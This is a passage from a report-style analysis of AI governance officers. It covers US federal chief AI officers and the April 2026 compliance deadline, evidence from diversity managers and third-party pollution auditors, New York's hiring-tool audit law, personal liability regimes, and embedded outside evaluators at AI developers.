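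Software that tests the AI system itself may be more useful than software that reviews documents about it. The automated checks in *Governance-as-Code* found all the problems that the manual audit had found in the chatbot and the text generator. For the chatbot, they took 18 hours, compared with 72 for the manual audit. However, the people who built the checks also ran the comparison, and neither case involved a housing or hiring decision. Checks that took 18 hours would use all the time the privacy manager has for one system in a year after training and routine work. The city could also run them only if the supplier gave it access.

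## What the AI officers appointed so far have done

US federal agencies have had chief AI officers (CAIOs) since 2024, and most of the larger civilian agencies publish a list of their AI systems every year. These officers have left the fullest public record of any group of AI officers. The most revealing part covers April 2026, when agencies had to bring their high-impact AI up to a minimum standard or switch it off.

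### Who got the job

A Biden administration memo told each federal agency to name an AI officer by late May 2024. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched public sources on 266 agencies and found that 80 had publicly named one by 20 October 2024, including all 24 of the main departments and agencies. Many of the others were part of a larger department and may have relied on its officer.

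Of the 80 officers, 71 held another senior post in the same agency, most often chief information officer (29 per cent) or chief data officer (15 per cent). Thirty-two had a first degree in science, engineering or mathematics, 34 had one in another field, and the backgrounds of the other 14 were not public. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of them had worked in AI. One person interviewed for the study thought the council where the officers meet had too little knowledge of AI. The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint someone from outside government, a professor of computer science.

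Few of the officers had much money for the job. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically ask Congress for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. The rest asked for an average of $270,000 to run the CAIO's office, which might pay for one or two people. The Defense Department, which Wang and colleagues treat as an outlier, requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

The CAIOs interviewed for the study disagreed about dual roles. Some defended them as practical when deadlines were tight and budgets small. An insider already knows the agency's systems and people, and colleagues may resist another executive post. In a small agency there may not be enough work for a full-time officer. CAIOs in larger agencies saw the benefits of a dedicated post, because the AI work and the questions from Congress, auditors and the press could overwhelm someone with another job. Both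 groups may be right about their own agencies, since the larger ones have many more systems.

The officers' first big task was to publish a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that their agency used no AI it covered, and 30 of the 35 largest agencies did. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 order required. The difference fits the argument that work gets done when someone is responsible for it, but the White House had also given the later order far more attention. The plans often lacked detail. Of 42 plans, 37 mentioned a governance board, but only 9 explained how the agency's safeguards for generative AI worked.

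#### The rosters since then

The Trump administration kept the post of chief AI officer (CAIO) but took the public list of officers off the government's AI website. FedScoop tried to rebuild the list in the summer of 2025, and its *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of about two dozen officers at the main agencies. Five were also chief information officers, five led their agency's data work and three were chief technology officers. The Treasury's CAIO was also counselor to the secretary. The health department had chosen a Yale undergraduate, according to Politico, and its chief information officer had since taken over as acting CAIO. In October 2026, CAIOs at several departments still held other posts.

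Six agencies did not identify their officers to FedScoop. Four, including Homeland Security, did not reply, and the Justice and Interior departments declined. The privacy chiefs whom Bamberger and Mulligan admired drew much of their influence from contacts with regulators and campaigners. Such contacts are hard to build for an officer whose agency won't give out their name.

### The power to promote, police and exempt

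M-25-21, the April 2025 memo from the Executive Office of the President, sets the current rules for CAIOs and gives them more standing than most data protection officers have. At the 24 main agencies, the CAIO must hold senior executive rank and serve as vice-chair of an AI board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. The CAIO also keeps the agency's list of AI uses, sets up the process for deciding which are high-impact, and arranges for independent review.

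The memo tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably officials accountable for the results of the programme that uses the AI, so the CAIO does not normally accept it. In the housing example, the head of benefits would accept it. The CAIO's strongest powers, over high-impact status, pilots and waivers, concern which rules apply.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. A CAIO can waive one of these seven safeguards only by finding in writing, after a risk assessment of that particular system, that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO must recertify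 each waiver every year and may revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

These conditions are careful, but the person who applies them also has to "champion" the agency's AI goals. A second job can worsen this conflict, because an officer who is also the chief information officer may have bought the system or may run it. A DPO probably could not hold that combination of roles under the X-FAB test.

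One argument for combining the roles is that offices bring their plans early to somebody who can help with money and software, and tend to avoid somebody who can only object. A CAIO may therefore pass the test of timing where a pure overseer would fail. The April 2026 deadline gives some evidence on whether CAIOs use that early knowledge to change anything.

### What happened at the deadline

For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69 per cent more than the year before. They labelled 445 of these high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445 (Government Executive, 2026). The deadline for these uses was 3 April 2026, and the memo has no procedure for extending it. The Biden administration's rules allowed extensions, which the CIO Council's *Guidance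 for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the most detailed account of the outcome. FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared the agencies' answers with the published lists.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
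| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed the compliance entries for all 90, and retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported that safeguards were in place, but its list had monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | 2 | Met some requirements, gave no information on appeals for either use, and retired a third use |
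| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met all the requirements, and took the label off a records system |
| Energy | 2 deployed | Took the label off both |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health | No update | Had published no revised list and did not reply |

No agency or auditor has published a government-wide total of AI uses assessed or stopped. The table includes five that agencies withdrew, four at Veterans Affairs and one at State. Labor and NASA did not say how many they had ended. Five withdrawals are still a real effect, of a kind that research on privacy officers and ethics boards rarely documents. But the deadline probably contributed as much as the officers did, and some of the withdrawn systems may return after testing.

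Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The figure is based on the 2025 lists, which several agencies revised around the deadline, so it may not include late improvements such as those at Veterans Affairs. An agency may also have a safeguard that it left off its list. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, noted that Veterans Affairs had published less detail about its safeguards than the year before, but said the department might still be applying them.

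The gaps in NASA's own list show that an agency's assurance is weak evidence too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a campaign group, summed up the year since the memo as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

Some gaps lasted well beyond April. By early June, the Agriculture Department's watchdog had reported that the department missed the deadline for high-impact systems, and the department accepted the watchdog's recommendations. In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report on the US tax agency, which had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of uses for AI.

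### Taking the label off

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The memo lists purposes presumed to be high-impact, including access to public housing, medical diagnosis and the screening of job applicants. An official can rebut the presumption in writing if the AI's output is not "a principal basis" for a significant decision, but must notify the CAIO, who can overrule the official.

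Agencies rebutted the presumption for 110 uses in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that had one of the Biden administration's risk labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. Eight uses gained a label for the first time.

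*Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact,’* published by FedScoop, reports that the health department listed nearly 450 AI uses, called two of them high-impact and rebutted the presumption of high impact for 13. The high-impact label covered 23 per cent of uses at Homeland Security, 36 per cent at Justice and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. One of the health department's 13 is a Palantir system that extracts information about parents whom border officials have separated from their children. The department labelled it safety-impacting in 2024 but dropped the label a year later, on the grounds that the system only pulls key facts out of scanned notices and isn't a principal basis for decisions.

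That reasoning has some basis, because a caseworker still decides what to do, but the caseworker may never look for the right person if the system misreads a parent's name. The same reasoning would exempt the city's housing software, which only makes recommendations. The memo allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but the term "principal basis" is vague enough to let an agency reach the answer it prefers. Friedler suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine.

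Some rebuttals are probably correct. The two Energy Department uses in the table were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and it is hard to see why anyone had called them high-impact. Outsiders can't easily tell which decisions were good, because the published reasons may be only two sentences long. The totals also don't show whether a CAIO approved a decision, resisted it or never read it.

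The personnel office has since made the high-impact label easier to avoid in hiring. In August 2026 it told agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A federal agency with a shortlisting tool like the city's, tested on only 50 women, might then conclude that it need not test further. Its CAIO could still insist on the label, but would be going against the personnel office's advice.

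#### Waivers

FedScoop found that agencies hardly ever used the formal waiver. In the one case it described, the Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

The low number of waivers is weak evidence that CAIOs apply the rules strictly, because project teams have an easier way to avoid the safeguards. A waiver removes one safeguard and commits the CAIO to yearly renewals, whereas an official below the CAIO can remove all seven at once by deciding that the system is not high-impact. A team that wants to avoid the work therefore has every reason to dispute the high-impact label before asking for a waiver.

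Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer (CAIO) a much wider power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the CAIO may waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at a civil liberties group, objected that the CAIO can lift a ban without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiry date.

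A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the directive doesn't free the department from the memo's seven safeguards. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, doubted that this would restrain a CAIO who wanted to find a justification. The directive also, in effect, strengthened the CAIO, who promotes AI, and weakened the chief privacy officer. The privacy officer used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure only that it "complies" with them.

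### Whether anyone is left to do the checking

A CAIO depends on other people to test systems, read the results and handle appeals, and agencies have lost many of those people since 2025. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the memo's seven safeguards, and a CAIO cannot provide it just by setting up a process.

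Dedicated posts do not solve this by themselves. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer runs a large organisation, but that officer too must both spread AI through the department and make sure it is used responsibly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found shortcomings in staffing and in cooperation between offices. According to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by then.

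GAO also noted that the officer used to report directly to the deputy secretary, the second most senior person in the department. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the post under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon drew up 64 strands of work on responsible AI in 2022, and one of the first that its parts completed was naming somebody to lead the work. Staffing the division meant to help these leads evidently proved harder.

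### Full-time and dual-hatted officers compared

Nobody has compared results at agencies with full-time CAIOs and those whose CAIOs also hold another job. A rough look at the 2025 roster suggests that holding two jobs does not determine the outcome. The CAIO at Veterans Affairs was also its chief technology officer, and the department completed the entries for 90 systems. The CAIO at Commerce was also its chief information officer, and that department published no update by the deadline. Some of these officers may have changed jobs before April 2026, and completed entries are weak evidence of oversight.

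A proper comparison would be difficult with so few full-time officers. Suppose 80 per cent of agencies with a full-time CAIO met a deadline and only 50 per cent of the others did. With 9 agencies in the first group and 71 in the second, as in the Stanford count, a standard statistical test would fail to detect that difference more than half the time. The agencies in the two groups would also differ in size and budget. Following agencies that switch from one arrangement to the other would be more informative.

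The officer's own hours may matter less than the ratio of staff to systems. One day of monitoring a month for each system, the allowance used earlier for a small town, comes to 1,080 days a year for the 90 systems at Veterans Affairs. That is work for about five people, so neither a full-time nor a dual-hatted CAIO could do it alone. The Labor Department reports a single high-impact use, which would need 12 days a year. A busy chief information officer could find that time, if the department's count is right.

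### Australia's officers

Australia has chosen a similar model, but there is less public evidence about it so far. Since late 2024, its federal agencies have had to name accountable officials, who carry out the government's policy on responsible AI and tell the central digital agency about new high-risk uses. In November 2025 the government added a second role, chief AI officer, which every agency was to fill by July 2026, mostly with existing senior staff.

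The new officers' main job is to lead the adoption of AI. Having a separate accountable official could avoid the conflict in the American post, as long as an agency doesn't give both roles to the same person. Small agencies will be tempted to combine the roles for the reasons the American CAIOs gave. The new officers' posts are too recent to have produced results. It would be better to look for results from the accountable officials, who have been in place longer and whose job is more about oversight.

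### Officers in private companies

Companies have mostly added AI to existing compliance jobs. In IAPP research published in 2024, about seven in ten chief privacy officers said they had taken on responsibility for AI governance. The IAPP mostly surveys people in privacy work, so its figures may overstate how often privacy staff get the job. The surveys also cover only who holds the duty and don't measure what changed. Unlike federal agencies, companies don't have to publish their AI uses, so there is no corporate equivalent of the April 2026 record.

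Some companies that develop the most capable models appoint an officer to oversee their own safety policies. The best known is the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This officer oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as its abilities become more dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish.

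On paper, this is one of the most powerful compliance posts held alongside another job. Under the policy at the time, the officer approved decisions to train or deploy models, checked major contracts, received staff reports of breaches and had to tell the board about serious ones. The chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model's abilities required stricter safeguards. At OpenAI, a staff committee makes recommendations under the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides, which is closer to the DPO's advisory role.

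Kaplan almost certainly had the technical understanding and access to top management that part-time officers often lack. His difficulty was the conflict of interest that X-FAB addresses, because a chief science officer helps decide what models the company builds and would then judge whether they were safe enough to release. As a co-founder, he also owned part of the company, which earns money from releasing them. The city's privacy manager has less power but also much less to lose if the housing software is delayed.

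There are some public signs that the officer has had an effect. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it admitted to minor breaches of the earlier version, including a set of tests it finished a few days late. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Both actions are consistent with having an officer who takes the policy seriously. But the accounts come from the company, and other executives may have wanted the same precautions, so outsiders can't tell what the officer contributed.

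## Whether the role works only under outside pressure

Internal officers rarely work without a regulator, customer or court also watching the organisation, so it is hard to tell whether the officer or the outsiders changed its conduct. If outside pressure alone changes conduct, the city should pay for inspections of its housing software and leave the privacy manager to handle records requests. But the officer may need that pressure to persuade colleagues, for example by telling the head of benefits what will happen if an inspector finds that tests are missing. Each may also do some good without the other.

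### Internal specialists and federal reviewers

*Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) followed 816 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Some had an internal specialist, in this case a diversity manager. Some had federal contracts, which exposed them to outside pressure through on-site reviews by the Labor Department. Others had both or neither. The paper tested whether five common personnel reforms did more for women and minorities in management where one of these monitors was present. Like Kalev's 2006 study, it compared each workplace with itself before and after a change.

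With no monitor, several reforms backfired. In the average workplace, tests for management jobs cut white women's share of those jobs from 22 to about 20 per cent. Black women's much smaller share fell by 14 per cent. Dobbin and his co-authors think managers resent rules that limit their choices and evade them, for example by testing only the applicants they do not want. The table shows the statistically reliable effects on white women and on black, Hispanic and Asian men and women.

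| Reform | No monitor | With a federal contract | With a diversity manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for management jobs | Losses for all seven groups | No losses | Losses for black men and black women |
| Performance ratings | Loss for white women | No losses | Gains for black men, black women and Hispanic women |
| Grievance procedures | Losses for six groups | Losses for black men and black women | Gain for black men; losses for white women, Hispanic women and Asian men |
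| Advertising jobs internally and written promotion paths | Mixed | No losses | Several gains, no losses |

The researchers estimated effects for 80 combinations of reform, monitor and demographic group, including white men. Monitoring made the reform work better for diversity in 27 of them and worse in three. Chance would produce about two in each direction, so the overall pattern is convincing, though some individual results are not. Many of the improvements only cancelled the damage a reform did without monitoring.

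The benefits office could undermine its own rules in the same way. If the city requires caseworkers to give a reason whenever they override the software, busy caseworkers may stop overriding it. Somebody who checks the override rate each quarter would notice the drop.

Dobbin and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of monitor strengthen each other. Each kind improved the reforms, but having both didn't seem to add any benefit beyond their separate effects. This counts against the claim that an officer achieves nothing without a regulator, and against the hope that a regulator makes an officer more effective.

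There is little evidence, though, that the officer works without outside pressure. About 77 per cent of the yearly observations with a diversity manager came from workplaces that also had a federal contract, which leaves roughly 300 of the study's 18,452 observations with a manager but no contract. Even those employers had to obey discrimination law and could face lawsuits. The study also provides little evidence on whether the manager's hours matter. It describes diversity managers as full-time staff, but one of its survey questions was only whether somebody was in charge of equal opportunity, so a few may have had other duties.

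A federal contract did not raise diversity by itself, and was associated with slightly fewer black women, Hispanic men and Asian men in management, but it made other reforms work better. Actual reviews and lawsuits were followed by more diversity but did not improve the reforms. The researchers conclude that the prospect of having to explain a decision makes managers use a reform properly. A regulator could therefore achieve a lot with a few inspections, provided that employers think they might be inspected.

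Outside pressure depends on politics as well as on inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 executive order under which the government reviewed federal contractors for race and sex discrimination. An employer that had kept its diversity manager still had someone to ask questions, though it might later reconsider the post.

### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Regulators that cannot inspect everyone often require organisations to hire outside auditors. Auditors may go easy on customers they depend on, as the ethics board that approved a fictitious device did. An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured the effect of removing this dependence.

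Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year for about a day each time, measures the plant's emissions and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator, which can fine the plant or close it. Auditors must have technical qualifications, and the regulator can decertify those who cheat.

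Few people trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $510) for an audit, but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. The new rules differed in four ways:

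- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians returned unannounced after a random 20 per cent of visits and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the best.

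With three visits a year, an auditor had about an even chance of at least one recheck at any given plant.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' plainer account of the project, shows how auditors did this. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one. The independent technicians found only 19 per cent in that range.

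The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more honestly under the new ones. They already knew how to measure smoke, so more training would have achieved little. This is a warning for proposals about AI auditors, which tend to concentrate on qualifications.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. Many plants had installed treatment equipment under pressure from the regulator and then left it switched off, a clear example of symbolic compliance. Honest measurement seems to have led some plants to turn the equipment on.

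In a separate part of the experiment, extra inspections had less effect. Retired officials from the regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues called this result preliminary and suggested that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. A recorded violation alone gives an organisation little reason to change.

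The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. AI audits are also harder to recheck than smoke measurements. Two technicians at the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest auditors could reach different ratios for the same hiring tool if they tested it on different applicants.

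Still, these plants became cleaner without anyone appointing a new internal officer. When outsiders can measure a harm and a regulator will punish it, an external check can provide much of the oversight alone. Somebody inside must then find the cause of a bad reading and fix it. In the housing case, an auditor could measure wrongful refusals, and the privacy manager might know that bad scans cause them.

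### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of AI deployers for longer than any other jurisdiction. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

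The audit produces the same kind of ratio as the trial of the shortlisting tool, but the law sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, however, and the published ratio could help someone bring a case under them.

#### What applicants could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, published by under 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

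Some of the others were probably breaking the law, but outsiders couldn't tell which, because an employer might not use such a tool or might have sent its notices by email. The law also applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software, and only the one that admits to giving the score the most weight needs an audit. The researchers called this "null compliance", because they could count employers that complied but not employers that broke the law.

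An in-house officer would be the natural person to make that call, but would find it hard to insist that the law applies. The maximum fine for one violation a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, explains why an employer's lawyers may consider it less risky not to publish. US federal agencies faced a similar choice over which AI systems to label high-impact, and many also removed labels.

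Publication probably skews the results too. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. This could be because the tools were good, or because employers kept bad results to themselves or decided, after seeing them, that the law didn't cover the tool. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, three firms produced more than half of the published reports. Unlike the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, these firms are hired by the employers whose tools they audit or by those employers' suppliers.

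A favourable ratio can hide discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which tools passed bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Averaging across jobs is one way this can happen. Suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 50 black and 40 white applicants for warehouse work, and 14 black and 30 white applicants for office work. Overall, it selects 32 per cent of black applicants and 35 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. For the office job alone, the ratio is 0.47.

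*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. They also leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to get access to the tool. An officer who receives a clean audit therefore needs to ask which applicants and jobs the figures cover.

#### What the enforcers could find

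The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, a poor choice for a law about software that applicants cannot see. A rejected applicant has no way to know whether a tool ranked them, whether the employer gave its score the most weight, or whether an auditor tested the tool.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in that period. The Comptroller's staff placed 12 test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and only three were routed correctly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17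 possible violations among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The second look at the same companies is the most useful part, for the same reason that rechecks were useful in Gujarat. Without it, it would have seemed from the department's figure of one problem in 32 that employers were obeying the law.

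The Comptroller recommended that the department stop depending on complaints, review employers systematically and use the city's own technical staff to judge which tools the law covers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised changes. DCI is one of the main firms selling the audits the law requires, so stricter enforcement would bring it customers.

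The department has changed since then. Its new commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani is Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November 2026 it also had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and tells companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy of using existing laws against AI companies.

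It is too early to say whether this will bring cases under the hiring law, because the department has many other targets, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still telling employers that compliance could tighten quickly *if* the department followed the Comptroller's advice. But the warnings still help an officer inside a company, because a personnel manager who wants a bias audit can now forward a letter from the company's lawyers, whereas in 2024 the manager could only point to a law that nobody enforced.

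The city has been slower to watch its own agencies. A 2026 follow-up found that it had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on agencies' use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still relied on agencies to declare which tools they use. A privacy manager at a city agency would get less outside help than one at a private company.

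### Making somebody personally liable

Regulators can also penalise individuals. An organisation may treat a fine as a business expense, but few managers are as willing to risk their own savings or licence to work. Personal liability could give a part-time officer a strong argument for more time and information, but it could also lead sensible people to refuse the job.

#### British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to show which executive was responsible for a failure. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but only if it proves that the manager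 did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An early version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began.

The most useful feature for AI oversight is that the executives who run the business need approval, as well as the heads of compliance. Under such a regime, the head of benefits would sign a statement accepting responsibility for the housing software, and the privacy manager would be responsible only for reviewing it. After a failure, the mayor would find it harder to blame the privacy manager.

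A regulator used the regime to penalise a technology chief in 2023. TSB, a British bank, had moved about five million customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An officer who accepts an AI supplier's word that its product is "robust across document types" makes much the same mistake.

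Such fines are rare, and this one came five years after the failure. Still, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation said the regime had a positive effect on how individuals behaved. The firms were answering their own regulator, which is a good reason to discount the figure. In July 2025 the government proposed to lighten the regime, partly because firms complained that approvals slowed down senior appointments. Slower appointments are a real problem, but a much smaller one than a shortage of people willing to serve.

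#### The SolarWinds case

The American case worried security officers far more. SolarWinds makes network management software for companies and government agencies. Russian spies hid malicious code in one of its updates, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It alleged that the company claimed on its website to follow good security practices while Brown and his colleagues discussed serious weaknesses among themselves.

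In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about how SolarWinds had described the attack afterwards, but let the claim about the website statement go ahead. The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025 and cannot bring the same case again. Brown paid no penalty, and no court decided whether he had misled investors, but he had spent two years as a defendant.

The SEC relied heavily on internal warnings, including Brown's own presentations, but the claim that survived concerned the difference between what the company told the public and what its staff believed. A careful officer can conclude that they should record the problem and refuse to approve a public statement that denies it. Another officer could conclude that it is safer to write nothing down, which would seriously weaken oversight because it depends on written objections.

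Concealment has led to criminal penalties. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and hiding a data breach. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

#### Whether liability helps a part-time officer

Liability strengthens an officer who can do something about the risk. A bank executive whose career is at stake can demand staff and delay a launch. The privacy manager, with 18 hours a year for each system, could respond to the same threat only by refusing the role or by adding reservations to every assessment. The people most likely to accept the role would be those who had not understood the risk.

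A workable rule would make the person who takes the decision, here the head of benefits, liable for it. The officer would be liable only for lying, hiding evidence or knowingly signing a false statement, and not for an honest mistake in a two-day review. The officer could then say to the head of benefits, "You will answer for this, so do you want the tests?" This is my own reading of the cases, since neither the British regime nor the American lawsuits tested part-time AI officers.

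### Outside assessors at the AI developers

Some companies that develop the most capable models have begun to let outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station permanently in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

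OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address the weakness Waldman found in the outside assessment of Google's privacy programme, which rested almost entirely on what Google said about itself. Someone with an employee's access can look at the records behind a claim. But the comparison with bank examiners is slightly too generous to the companies. A bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and agreed to the terms voluntarily. An assessor who wants to stay therefore has some reason to be tactful, even with a right to publish.

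The White House has since set a deadline for a larger group of companies. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary and stem from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so for at least a few weeks the auditors may have no common standard to check the companies against.

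The accord treats the internal team and the outside auditor as partners, which fits the finding that each kind of monitor helps separately. But it has companies hire their auditors. If each company picks and pays its own, and nobody rechecks the auditor's work, the arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat that produced so many readings just under the limit. The six companies and their auditors are more visible than a textile plant, and a false report could do lasting damage to an auditor's reputation. However, accounting firms also had reputations to protect, and that did not always keep their audits honest.

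#### Why the city will not get six examiners

Few deployers could have this sort of scrutiny. If METR's six staff at Anthropic work there full time, 220 days a year each, they provide 1,320 working days a year. Spread over a thousand hospitals, councils and employers, that would be about ten hours each, roughly what the privacy manager has left for each system after the quarterly checks. METR's presence at both companies suggests that the specialists are also scarce.

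A deployer also has much less to show an outside assessor than a developer does. At Anthropic, an assessor can examine a model where its developers work. At a benefits office, even a highly skilled assessor would have to write to the supplier and wait for an answer. *Null Compliance* notes that auditors of hiring tools usually have the same problem.

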